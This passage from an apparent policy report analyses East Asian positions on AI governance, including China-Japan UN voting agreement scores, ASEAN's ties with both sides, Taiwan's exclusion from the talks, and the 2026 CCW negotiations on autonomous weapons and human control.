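South Korean President Lee Jae Myung can also talk to both Japan and China. On 17 November 2026 he met Takaichi in Manila, where they promised closer cooperation on supply chains and energy and Lee accepted an invitation to visit Japan in January, according to *Lee, Takaichi address upcoming US-China-Russia talks* (Yi, 2026). The next day Lee met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and they nearly finished extending their countries' free trade agreement to services and investment, according to *Lee asks for Xi's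 'constructive role' over Korean Peninsula issues* (Yi, 2026). Takaichi left Shenzhen without holding talks with Xi, according to *Japan's Takaichi Ends APEC Summit without Talks with China's Xi* (Jiji Press, 2026).

This makes South Korea the obvious go-between if China and Japan ever want one on AI. Lee has shown interest in the role. In Manila he presented past cooperation among the three countries as a model for today's crises (Ji, 2026, *Lee invokes past Korea-China-Japan unity as model for today's crises*). In Shenzhen he promoted a new Asia-Pacific AI Center that would draw on APEC members' expertise.

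But South Korea has little leverage to spare for AI. Lee mainly asked Xi for help with North Korea. South Korea's leading chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix, also run large factories in China that need American permission to import some of their equipment. South Korea can host talks between China and the United States, but because it depends on both, it would take a considerable risk by pressing either one to accept limits.

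### Southeast Asian states join both sides

ASEAN comes closer to acting as a bloc. Its members adopted a voluntary guide to AI governance in 2024 and expanded it to cover generative AI a year later. They also have a working group on the subject, which Singapore chairs.

China and Japan both court ASEAN as a group. China has promised it a centre for AI applications, according to Caixin Global. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group announced in its Action Plan that Japan and Singapore planned to map the Hiroshima code against ASEAN's expanded guide. This would help companies see how far following one set of recommendations also satisfies the other.

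Individual members have taken part on both sides:

| Country | With China | With Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Founding member of WAICO | Sent a minister to the Friends Group's meeting in March 2026 |
| Laos | Founding member of WAICO | Belongs to the Friends Group and sent a minister to the same meeting |
| Vietnam | Signed WAICO's founding agreement in late July 2026 | Joined the Friends Group in December 2024 |
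| Thailand | Its prime minister attended the Shanghai conference in July 2026 | Belongs to the Friends Group and helps lead a workshop |

Thailand's foreign ministry planned the workshop with the OECD, Britain and Japan. It is meant to test a toolkit for putting the OECD's AI principles into practice and to collect suggestions from Southeast Asia. In Shanghai, Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, called for countries to use AI against online fraud and human trafficking, and welcomed China's participation in a Thai platform for sharing intelligence across borders. Hun Manet, Cambodia's prime minister, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, and urged countries not to let AI become a geopolitical divide.

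At least three of the 37 states that had signed WAICO's agreement by the end of July also belong to the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group. Laos and Serbia, both WAICO founders, appear on the group's 2025 membership list. Vietnam is the third, and the Hiroshima AI Process' *News & Updates* gives the date it joined. Indonesia is probably a fourth, since it sent a minister to the meeting in Tokyo.

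The true overlap may be larger, because Xinhua and Caixin Global named only some of WAICO's 29 founders. The Friends Group also grew from 58 members in October 2025, according to the Hiroshima AI Process (2025), to 70 by August 2026.

Even a much larger overlap in membership would be weak evidence of which rules these governments prefer, because neither group requires much of its members. A small country that joins both gets two sets of training courses without offending anyone, so it has little reason to refuse either.

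The United States could provide such a reason by shutting out countries that join China's framework, as the State Department warned in its draft letter. But the US chip rule of November 2026 covered Singapore as well as Indonesia, so Southeast Asian governments cannot count on loyalty to get them easier access to chips.

### North Korea and Taiwan

North Korea belongs to none of these three forums. It took its clearest position on AI governance in November 2026, when it co-sponsored Russia's draft resolution at the UN with Belarus, Burkina Faso and Nicaragua, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The draft requires respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system, but the co-sponsors presumably did not support it because of its requirements. North Korea's 2024 mutual defence treaty with Russia explains its support better than any regional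 agreement does. China backed the draft but did not co-sponsor it.

Taiwan matters a great deal to AI but has little voice in international negotiations over it. The General Assembly gave China's seat to the People's Republic in 1971, and Taiwan has had no representation at the UN since. It cannot vote on AI resolutions or send a government delegation to the Global Dialogue. China would almost certainly keep it out of WAICO as well. Taiwan can take part in APEC, under the name Chinese Taipei, because APEC's members are "economies" rather than states.

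Taiwan's exclusion could become a practical problem for a treaty. If governments wanted to track advanced AI chips from the factory to the data centre, they would need TSMC's records and probably inspectors in Taiwan, but Taiwan's government could not join a UN treaty to provide either.

Some international bodies include Taiwan in their work without treating it as a member state. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants under an arrangement that also involves the United States, although Taiwan is not a member of the agency. Taiwan also takes part in the commission that manages tuna fishing in the western Pacific, as a "fishing entity". China belongs to both bodies and has tolerated these arrangements. It might find a similar arrangement for chips harder to accept, since chips are a large part of Taiwan's importance to the rest of the world.

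### Is there an East Asian bloc?

East Asia does not have a negotiating bloc on AI. The main reason to expect one is that the same governments have cooperated on other issues. Besides the currency arrangement, China, Japan, South Korea and the ASEAN states negotiated the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a binding trade treaty that took effect in 2022 and includes rules on moving data across borders.

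The domestic AI rules of China, Japan and South Korea are also becoming more alike. China and South Korea both require labels on AI-generated content, and Japan is following South Korea towards binding duties for the most capable models. All three governments treat AI mainly as a source of growth. These similarities would leave officials with less to argue about if they negotiated common rules.

But governments can arrive at similar laws without consulting each other, and the EU also requires labels. The trade treaty is also a discouraging model, because an agreement on frontier AI with the same exemptions would hardly restrain anyone. Any member can override the treaty's data rules to protect what it considers its essential security interests, and the others cannot challenge the decision. Members also cannot take disputes over the electronic commerce chapter to the treaty's arbitration panels.

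The best evidence against an East Asian bloc on AI is that China and Japan have agreed on little without the United States. The APEC texts required American consent, so they aren't evidence of a distinctly East Asian position. At their 2024 summit, the leaders of China, Japan and South Korea issued a declaration of their own, but on AI they promised little more than to talk. A dispute over Taiwan then kept them from meeting for those talks.

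The lack of an East Asian bloc both hurts and helps the chances of a treaty. Negotiators would have to win over Tokyo, Seoul and the Southeast Asian capitals one by one, but none of these governments would have to reopen a regional position before making a concession.

If East Asian states begin to coordinate on AI, they are more likely to start with online fraud than with frontier models. Every government in the region has victims to protect, and none would have to give up a strategic advantage to cooperate. Anutin raised the issue in Shanghai, the APEC leaders listed scams among the risks of digital technology, and China, Japan and South Korea promised in 2024 to work together against cross-border fraud.

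## How often have China and Japan voted and signed the same way?

China and Japan took the same position on 11 of the 17 main international texts on AI where both governments' choices are reasonably clear. The texts date from February 2023 to November 2026. In five of the other six cases, Japan supported a text while China abstained or did not sign. The two have been on opposite sides of a recorded vote only once, in November 2026, when China backed a Russian draft and Japan voted against it.

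### Declarations and texts without a vote

| Date | Text | Supporters | China | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | REAIM call to action, The Hague | About 60 states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 states and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mar 2024 | UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | No vote | Co-sponsor | Co-sponsor | Lead sponsor |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | 27 states and the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
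| Jul 2024 | UN resolution on capacity-building | No vote | Lead sponsor | Co-sponsor | Co-sponsor |
| Sep 2024 | REAIM blueprint, Seoul | About 60 states | No | Yes | Yes |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 signatories | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aug 2025 | UN resolution creating the AI panel and Dialogue | No vote | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Feb 2026 | REAIM principles, A Coruña | 35 states | No | Unclear | No |
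| Feb 2026 | Delhi summit declaration | More than 80 states | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Netherlands and South Korea started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits in 2023. At the third summit, in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the principles. News reports named South Korea, Britain and Germany among the main supporters but did not mention Japan, so the counts here exclude the principles.

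On the six other declarations, China and Japan made the same choice four times, Japan and the United States five times, and China and the United States three times. By this measure, Japan is slightly closer to its ally, the United States, than to China. Japan also endorsed a separate American-led declaration on military AI in 2023, which China did not endorse.

The Seoul ministerial statement is the most relevant of these texts to a treaty on frontier AI. In it, ministers discussed setting thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless developers reduced them. Chinese officials attended the summit, but China did not sign. That could mean that Beijing disliked the idea of thresholds, that officials could not get approval in time, or that China did not want to sign a text drafted mainly by American allies. Governments do not have to explain why they did not sign a statement, so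 a missing signature is much harder to interpret than a no vote.

We can learn even less from texts that the General Assembly adopts without a vote. In March 2024 more than 120 countries co-sponsored the first US resolution on AI, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024), and the Morning Star reported that China was one of them. Four months later the United States co-sponsored China's resolution. A government can let a text pass without adding its name, so co-sponsoring is a somewhat better sign of support than silence. But the two countries may also have been trading favours.

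Adoption by consensus can be weak evidence that a country supports a resolution, as the American record on the UN's scientific panel shows. In August 2025 the United States let the resolution that created the panel pass without a vote. It showed the same day that it was willing to vote alone, casting the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Six months later it forced the vote on the panel's members.

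### Eight recorded votes

States have to be more explicit in a recorded vote. The table gives the result in the full General Assembly, except for the last row, where only a committee has voted so far.

| Date | Subject | Yes–no–abstain | China | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 152–4–11 | Abstained | Yes | Yes |
| Dec 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166–3–15 | Abstained | Yes | Yes |
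| Dec 2024 | Military AI | 159–2–5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dec 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Abstained | Yes | No |
| Dec 2025 | Military AI | 167–5–5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dec 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems | 118–9–44 | Abstained | Abstained | No |
| Feb 2026 | Members of the UN scientific panel | 117–2–2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nov 2026 | Russia's draft on AI governance | 79–57–47 | Yes | No | No |

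The counts for December 2025 come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. UN press officers usually name only the states that voted no or abstained. Japan is in neither group for the 2025 vote on autonomous weapons, and 177 of the 193 members took part, so it almost certainly voted yes. This inference is weaker for the vote on the scientific panel, because 72 members did not vote, but American allies in Asia voted yes and Japan probably did too.

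Autonomous weapons are the only subject on which China and Japan have repeatedly differed. China has abstained from the vote every year, while Japan has supported a text that encourages governments to work towards future negotiations.

China and Japan both voted for the 2025 version of the broader resolution on military AI in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament (United Nations, *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee*, 2025). The resolution set up informal discussions in Geneva, which Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, describes as a three-day gathering to exchange views and consider next steps. Klare reports that the United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but now warned of a path towards "centralized control over a critical technology".

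China and Japan cast the same vote on a nuclear weapons resolution, but probably for different reasons. The Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of the systems used to command nuclear weapons, including any that contain AI. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against. China was not among the nine that voted against, so it abstained. Japan has no nuclear weapons but depends on American ones for protection, and the United States, Britain and France all voted no. Japan also abstained in committee, saying that it had considered the balance between AI's opportunities and risks, according to TRANSCEND's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*. That explanation could fit almost any vote, and a wish not to embarrass its ally seems at least as likely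 a reason.

When the Assembly appointed the scientific panel, China's representative asked the panel's members to make capacity-building a "core issue", according to the United Nations. China therefore supported the panel partly as a way to help developing countries, a different purpose from judging how dangerous frontier models are.

### The vote of November 2026

The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions and includes every member state, approved Russia's draft in late November. Under the draft, governments would confirm the UN as a place to discuss how civilian AI can help development. It also covers support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

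Reports differ on the number of abstentions. Kommersant and Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) gave 42, in articles built around comments by Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN. EconoTimes gave 47, which is more reliable because it comes from the UN's press release.

China's vote is less certain than Japan's. Mills reported that China backed the draft, which fits Beijing's long-standing support for UN rules, but a roll call would be stronger evidence.

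| Government | Vote | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Yes | The draft creates no duplicate processes |
| Cuba | Yes | Developing countries need a real part in making AI and its rules |
| Mexico | Yes | Supported the draft, but wanted respect for the panel's and the Dialogue's existing mandates |
| Zambia | Abstained | Poorer countries have no secured funds to take part in the second Dialogue |
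| United States | No | The draft favours particular technologies and approaches |
| Ireland, for the EU | No | The draft departs from an earlier commitment and prejudges another UN process |
| Canada, with Australia and New Zealand | No | Mainly procedural |

Britain objected that the vote itself proved there was no consensus. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted no. Chumakov told Sputnik that the draft's supporters did not want a few governments and companies to decide their digital future. He accused Western governments of using pretexts to delay decisions, especially on technology sharing and development aid.

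The procedural objections reflected a real concern. The process Ireland had in mind was probably the coming review of the Global Digital Compact, at which governments may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Whoever writes the first resolution on that subject has an advantage in later talks, and many governments would not want Russia to have that advantage.

Russia won clearly under the Assembly's rules, which ignore abstentions, but only 43% of participating states voted yes. At least 55 of the 134 members of the Group of 77 did not support the draft. Zambia's abstention suggests one reason, which is that a country that cannot afford to send a delegation may care more about travel funding than about who sponsors a text.

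EconoTimes reports that the committee approved 13 texts, 12 of them by recorded vote, so a divided vote was not unusual in itself. However, the AI draft was far more divisive than a text on trade, which passed by 134 votes to 3, or one on dust storms, which passed by 179 to 3.

The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026 and had apparently not voted on it by the 5th. The same governments vote in both places, so the result is unlikely to change much unless some of the 47 oppose it.

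### The agreement score

Political scientists often summarise voting records with an agreement score. A yes counts as 1, an abstention as 0 and a no as −1. For each vote, the agreement between two states is:

agreement = 1 − |difference between their votes| ÷ 2

Two identical votes score 1, a yes and a no score 0, and an abstention paired with a yes or a no scores 0.5. In a December 2025 vote on autonomous weapons, for example, China abstained and Japan voted yes, so their agreement on that vote is 0.5. The score for the pair is the average over all the votes.

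| Vote | China–Japan | Japan–US | China–US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Military AI, 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Military AI, 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear command, 2025 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scientific panel, 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Russia's draft, 2026 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5.5** | **4.5** | **3** |
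| **Average (total ÷ 8)** | **0.69** | **0.56** | **0.38** |

Japan has voted more like China than like the United States, even though it follows Washington closely on chips. This is because American policy changed. Japan and the United States agreed completely in the three votes before President Trump returned to office, but their agreement score has been 0.30 in the five votes since. The score for China and Japan hardly moved, from 0.67 to 0.70, and neither government changed its vote on resolutions that recurred from year to year.

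China and Japan, with a score of 0.69, agree less than a typical pair of UN members. Most UN resolutions pass by large majorities, so nearly any two states will agree most of the time. Two voting states picked at random would score 0.92 on average on the 2025 military AI resolution, and about 0.85 over all eight votes. Japan and the United States are even further below the average, mainly because the United States has so often voted with a handful of others against almost everyone else.

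### How fragile the numbers are

With only eight votes, one mistaken assumption can change the ranking. If Japan was absent for the vote on the scientific panel, its scores with China and with the United States are both 0.64. If China abstained on Russia's draft, its score with Japan rises to 0.75.

The scores also depend on which votes are counted. The First Committee voted separately on several paragraphs of the 2025 military AI text, and on at least four of them China and Japan voted yes while the United States voted no. Counting those four would raise the score for China and Japan to 0.79 and lower the score for Japan and the United States to 0.38, without any change in government policy. Similarly, counting autonomous weapons three times gives one Chinese abstention a lot of weight. The calculation includes military votes only through December 2025, so any votes in the 2026 session could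 change the averages.

The other problem is that governments' votes depend on who proposes a text and how, as well as on what it contains. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations that created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and both China and Japan accepted the result. Japan then opposed a Russian-sponsored draft on support for the same two bodies. Some of the wording must have mattered too, since the United States complained about the substance, but Japan would probably have been more willing to accept a similar text from Spain.

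The same thing happens outside AI. In December 2025 China was one of only five states to vote against Japan's resolution on steps towards a world without nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations. Neither China nor Japan has so far been the main sponsor of an AI text put to a vote, so neither has had to vote on the other's proposal. If Japan asked the Assembly to endorse the Hiroshima code, or China asked it to endorse WAICO, their rate of agreement would probably fall.

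### Where the two governments divide

China and Japan largely agree that AI should help poorer countries develop, that scientists should assess it for the UN, and that governments should discuss its military uses. They have supported texts on all three, some with American backing and some against American opposition. A negotiator could reasonably start from this common ground, though it consists mostly of reports, training and meetings.

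China and Japan differ mildly on autonomous weapons, where China has abstained rather than voted no. An abstention leaves a government free to join later, and it strains diplomatic relations less than opposing more than 150 other states.

China and Japan disagree more sharply over who should write the rules. Japan signed the Seoul ministerial statement and the Council of Europe's convention, and China signed neither. Japan has not joined WAICO, which China founded. In November they disagreed about a text that would have affirmed the UN's role, although Japan has accepted that role in resolutions sponsored by others.

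The General Assembly has never voted on limiting frontier AI, so the voting record doesn't show whether China and Japan agree on the most important question for a treaty. Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Six months later in Seoul, Japan signed a ministerial statement on thresholds for that harm, but China did not.

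## What have the talks on autonomous weapons shown?

In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the United States, China, Russia and Japan have come closer than anywhere else to bargaining together over an AI treaty. The talks began in 2014, and in November 2026 governments again put off deciding whether the result should be legally binding. Their positions cut across the usual blocs. The United States and Russia resisted many of the same rules, China and Japan both wanted to keep talking until everyone agreed, and the supporters of a treaty included members of the EU and of BRICS.

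### The expert group and its rules

Governments hold the talks under the CCW, the convention they used in 1996 to restrict landmines. Its 128 parties add a separate protocol for each type of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. The most encouraging precedent is the 1995 protocol that banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them.

In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them. In 2023 they instructed it to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Consensus gave every party a veto over every paragraph. Leaving the nature of the instrument open allowed opponents of a treaty to take part without conceding that there would be one. The group had to finish by the end of 2026, in time for the convention's Review Conference, held every five years.

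The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft known as the rolling text and revised it after each round of comments. One version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), begins with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any state could reopen a paragraph on the last day.

The group did agree to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. The final version of this description excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the time. It therefore covers a drone sent to find and destroy any tank in a valley, but not a missile that a pilot fires at a particular tank.

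### China's five conditions

In a working paper of April 2018, China proposed a much narrower description of the weapons that governments should ban, listing five basic characteristics. If an army sent a hundred drones over a town to find and kill anyone carrying a rifle, and no one approved the individual strikes, the description still would not cover the drones as long as an officer could recall them.

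| China's condition | What it means | Do the drones meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Doubtful, because an officer can step in |
| No possibility of termination | Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and injures regardless of conditions, situation or target | No, because it looks for rifles |
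| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | No, if its software is fixed before launch |

The diplomats wrote that the characteristics of these weapons should include, but not be limited to, these five. This most naturally means that a weapon must have all five. The drones lack at least three, so China's ban would not cover them, even though they might kill a farmer carrying a hunting rifle. They easily fit the Geneva group's description.

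China would give up very little under the ban. The laws of war already forbid weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop. China also said in 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development.

In a second working paper in July 2022, China used the same five characteristics to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it said governments should prohibit. It added a category of "acceptable" weapons, which it said governments should regulate. These could be highly autonomous, but they would have to stay under human control, comply with the laws of war and allow a person to suspend them at any time.

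Some weapons fall into neither category. A drone that flies beyond radio range to hunt for enemy radars, for example, isn't acceptable because no one can suspend it, but it isn't unacceptable either, since it attacks only radars and does not learn. The gap is serious because armies want autonomy partly so that their weapons keep working when an enemy jams the radio link.

China's approach could still be useful in the talks, because many supporters of a treaty also want to prohibit some systems and regulate the rest. The disagreement is mainly over which systems to prohibit. If China accepted strict rules for the regulated systems, its narrow category of prohibited ones would matter much less.

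### Japan's promise about its own weapons

Japan told the UN in a May 2024 paper, summarised by 日本時事新聞, that it did not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons with no human involvement. It added that nobody should use a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and that people cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

Japan wants to keep weapons that combine autonomy with some human involvement. Japanese officials have argued that such systems can reduce human error and save labour, a pressing concern for armed forces that recruited only about half the people they sought in fiscal 2023. How much the promise restrains Japan depends on what counts as involvement. An officer who launches the hundred drones and can recall them is involved in some sense, so Japan's promise would not clearly rule out those drones either.

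Japan said the talks should lead to effective rules rather than legally binding provisions. It wanted every relevant state to take part, including those with the most advanced technology. It argued that in a harsh security environment, rules would work only if everyone agreed to them. Its concern about security is reasonable, given that its neighbours include China, North Korea and Russia. Japan's position also fits its general preference for voluntary rules on AI.

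China has therefore proposed a legally binding ban on a weapon that hardly anyone wants, while Japan has made a somewhat broader promise about its own conduct but prefers to keep it non-binding. Neither government would have to give up a weapon it is likely to find useful.

By September 2026, China, Japan and South Korea were making very similar public statements. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, China's delegate hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for further work under the convention. Japan's delegate also wanted to continue there and to work towards "rules that can command consensus". South Korea's delegate called the expert group the most appropriate forum and stressed the need to include all the major states. None of the three asked for negotiations on a binding treaty to begin.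 They may not have been coordinating, since waiting for consensus suits any state content with the present rules.

### How a ban on uncontrolled weapons disappeared

The clause on human control became weaker in stages. It was the most important in the draft because it would have determined how much a person must know and do before a machine kills someone.

| Version | What the clause required |
|---|---|
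| November 2024 | A duty to ensure "context-appropriate human control and judgement", and a ban on weapons without it |
| December 2025 | Human judgement and control "is needed", and states "should ensure" it through five measures. No separate ban |
| September 2026 | "Control and human judgment", which people may exercise directly or indirectly, with fewer safeguards |

The early draft combined a positive duty with a prohibition. According to *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons*, by the British disarmament group Article 36, this structure had wide support. The prohibition would have required a government to give up any weapon that no one could properly control, whereas a duty alone lets it keep the weapon and argue about whether its procedures are good enough.

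During 2025 governments argued about whether human control of autonomous weapons could be indirect. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the chair asking whether people could exercise control before the system selects and engages a target. If they can, an officer who sets the search area and the type of target in the morning may be in control of an attack that evening. A strict rule against indirect control would prohibit many of the weapons that armies want for use when signals are jammed. The states that wanted more flexibility evidently won, since Italy's delegate later described the agreed text as recognising control "exercised directly or indirectly".

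The December 2025 draft no longer included a ban on weapons without human control. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked the chair to add an explicit ban. It also objected to the removal of a requirement that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using it. The draft required only that these people be able to adequately anticipate and control the effects. This is less demanding because an operator may know roughly what a system will do without being able to explain why it selected a particular target.

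The December draft still contained useful safeguards. States were to stop weapons from significantly changing their own missions without human intervention, including through machine learning during an operation. They were also to make sure they could deactivate a weapon in time, and to have a person assess the legal obligations with "due regard for ethical considerations".

Most of the remaining cuts came at the end. Xinhua, citing The Washington Post, reported that American and Russian diplomats reworked the text on the last day of the September session. They removed requirements that systems operate predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that people review the targets an AI system had identified. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) places the changes in the final 15 hours. Similar wording about predictability had evidently returned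 to the draft since December.

Each of the two countries sent about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as most other delegations had. Small delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. The meeting was closed, with the UN's cameras off and no outside observers.

The Post relied on documents and three anonymous people, but delegates publicly confirmed the general picture. Austria's delegate complained at the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. France's delegate listed several subjects missing from the final text, including limits on a system's ability to modify its own mission.

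The last omission concerned a danger China had been warning about since 2018. The December safeguard dealt with weapons that change their own mission by learning, which comes close to the fifth of China's conditions. Yet China's delegate welcomed the final report without mentioning that the safeguard had been dropped. None of these accounts names China as having asked for the cuts. It may have opposed some of the deleted text in private, but it avoided the blame and had no need to block anything itself while the United States and Russia were doing so.

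Domestic policy may explain part of the American position. Several of the deleted provisions resembled parts of a 2023 Pentagon directive, which calls for human judgement in checking autonomous weapons. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update that directive within 90 days, but the Pentagon had not published a new version by late September. American diplomats may not have wanted to accept international wording that their government was about to abandon.

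The agreed text still has some value. It calls for a responsible human chain of command, limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an operation, and the ability to stop a weapon where feasible. It also covers biased data and people's tendency to trust machines too much. The American delegate praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as "critical advances in our collective thinking". But Russia's delegate said states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. If they do, two armies could follow the same text and give their operators very different amounts of control.

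Support for a treaty grew while the draft weakened. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention among the supporters by August 2026, just over half of the 128. The growth made little difference because the same few states could still block a consensus.

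### What the Review Conference decided

The Review Conference ran in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. The parties endorsed the elements from September but did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Instead, they gave the expert group two more years to draft an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

Several proposals were on the table, as 日本時事新聞 reports:

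| Proposal or decision | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
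| **Decision** | **An instrument of undecided legal nature** | **Report in 2028** | **10 days a year** |

The United States argued that governments could update a non-binding text more easily as technology changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said nobody had shown that autonomous weapons needed new legal restrictions. The seven states replied that governments should settle the remaining disputes in negotiations rather than by repeating the same discussions.

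The conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons because the convention requires consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a count by Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the United States and Russia were among the states that opposed a mandate to do so. The parties could not even adopt the conference's agenda or rules of procedure.

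Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), regretted that the parties had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both have a point. The Americans, who had proposed five years, settled for two. The group will now write an instrument rather than just a list of elements for one, although the decision does not contain the word "negotiate".

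The group will next meet on 1–5 March 2027. In its 2028 report, it must recommend by consensus whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol, so any government that opposed a treaty in 2026 can do so again. The extra time will help if the remaining disagreements are technical, such as when to review a weapon after a software update, but it will do little to persuade a government that does not want to be bound.

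### Should supporters take the treaty elsewhere?

Supporters could instead write a treaty through the UN General Assembly. The Assembly can call a conference that decides by vote, or adopt a finished text and open it for signature, though it cannot impose a treaty on states. Supporters seem to have enough votes. On 29 October 2026 an Assembly committee voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

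That majority would probably shrink if the question were whether to move the talks out of Geneva. South Africa's delegate wanted a clear negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks outside the convention, because fragmentation could deepen divisions. India's delegate opposed parallel sets of rules, and Russia's delegate called discussion in other forums counterproductive.

Panama raised a possible middle course under Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. A single state could not then veto the start of negotiations, but it might still be able to veto the result, because Article 8 requires states to adopt new protocols in the same way as the original convention, which they adopted by consensus.

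Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued for leaving the existing talks in *An Agenda for Action* (2022). They recommended a process with a clear deadline and decisions by vote, as in the talks that banned landmines and cluster munitions. They said a treaty reached this way can stigmatise a weapon and so influence even governments that refuse to join.

The UN General Assembly can adopt a treaty that a few states have blocked in a forum that requires consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports, at such a conference. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Japan joined in 2014. China abstained but joined in 2020, which shows that it may later join a treaty it did not support at first, although this one does not require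 it to give up any weapon.

The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons does require this of its members. It passed with 122 votes in favour, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. Japan has also stayed out, because it relies on American nuclear protection. Supporters say the treaty strengthens the taboo against nuclear weapons, but it has not visibly reduced any country's arsenal.

Autonomous weapons are more like nuclear weapons in this respect, because the leading military powers expect to need them. Opponents of leaving Geneva therefore have a strong argument. 日本時事新聞 applies it to Japan, noting that a protocol without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would bind Japan but leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

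A norm against autonomous weapons would also be harder to enforce through public shame than one against landmines. A mine leaves physical evidence, and almost everyone agrees on what counts as one. But the same drone can attack with or without a person's approval, depending on its software settings, and the wreckage may not show which way it was used. A government accused of breaking the norm could say that an officer had approved the strike.

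A treaty could still be useful despite these objections. Dozens of countries build or buy armed drones, and many of them might join. Common rules could limit what they buy and discourage some companies from selling systems that no one can supervise. Armies that fight alongside a member might also have to adjust their procedures. The main drawback would be that the United States, Russia and China would have no part in writing the rules and even less reason to follow them.

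The option of leaving the talks may be most useful as a threat. Russia and India have warned against a parallel process, which suggests they think it would have some effect. Supporters could prepare to start negotiating a treaty in the General Assembly if the 2028 report does not recommend a protocol. That would force the states now blocking a protocol to choose between a text they could influence and one they could not. The threat might fail, since the United States has shown it is willing to be outvoted. It would also be much weaker in talks on frontier AI, which could achieve little without the United States and China.

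## Can the United States and China settle AI safety between themselves?

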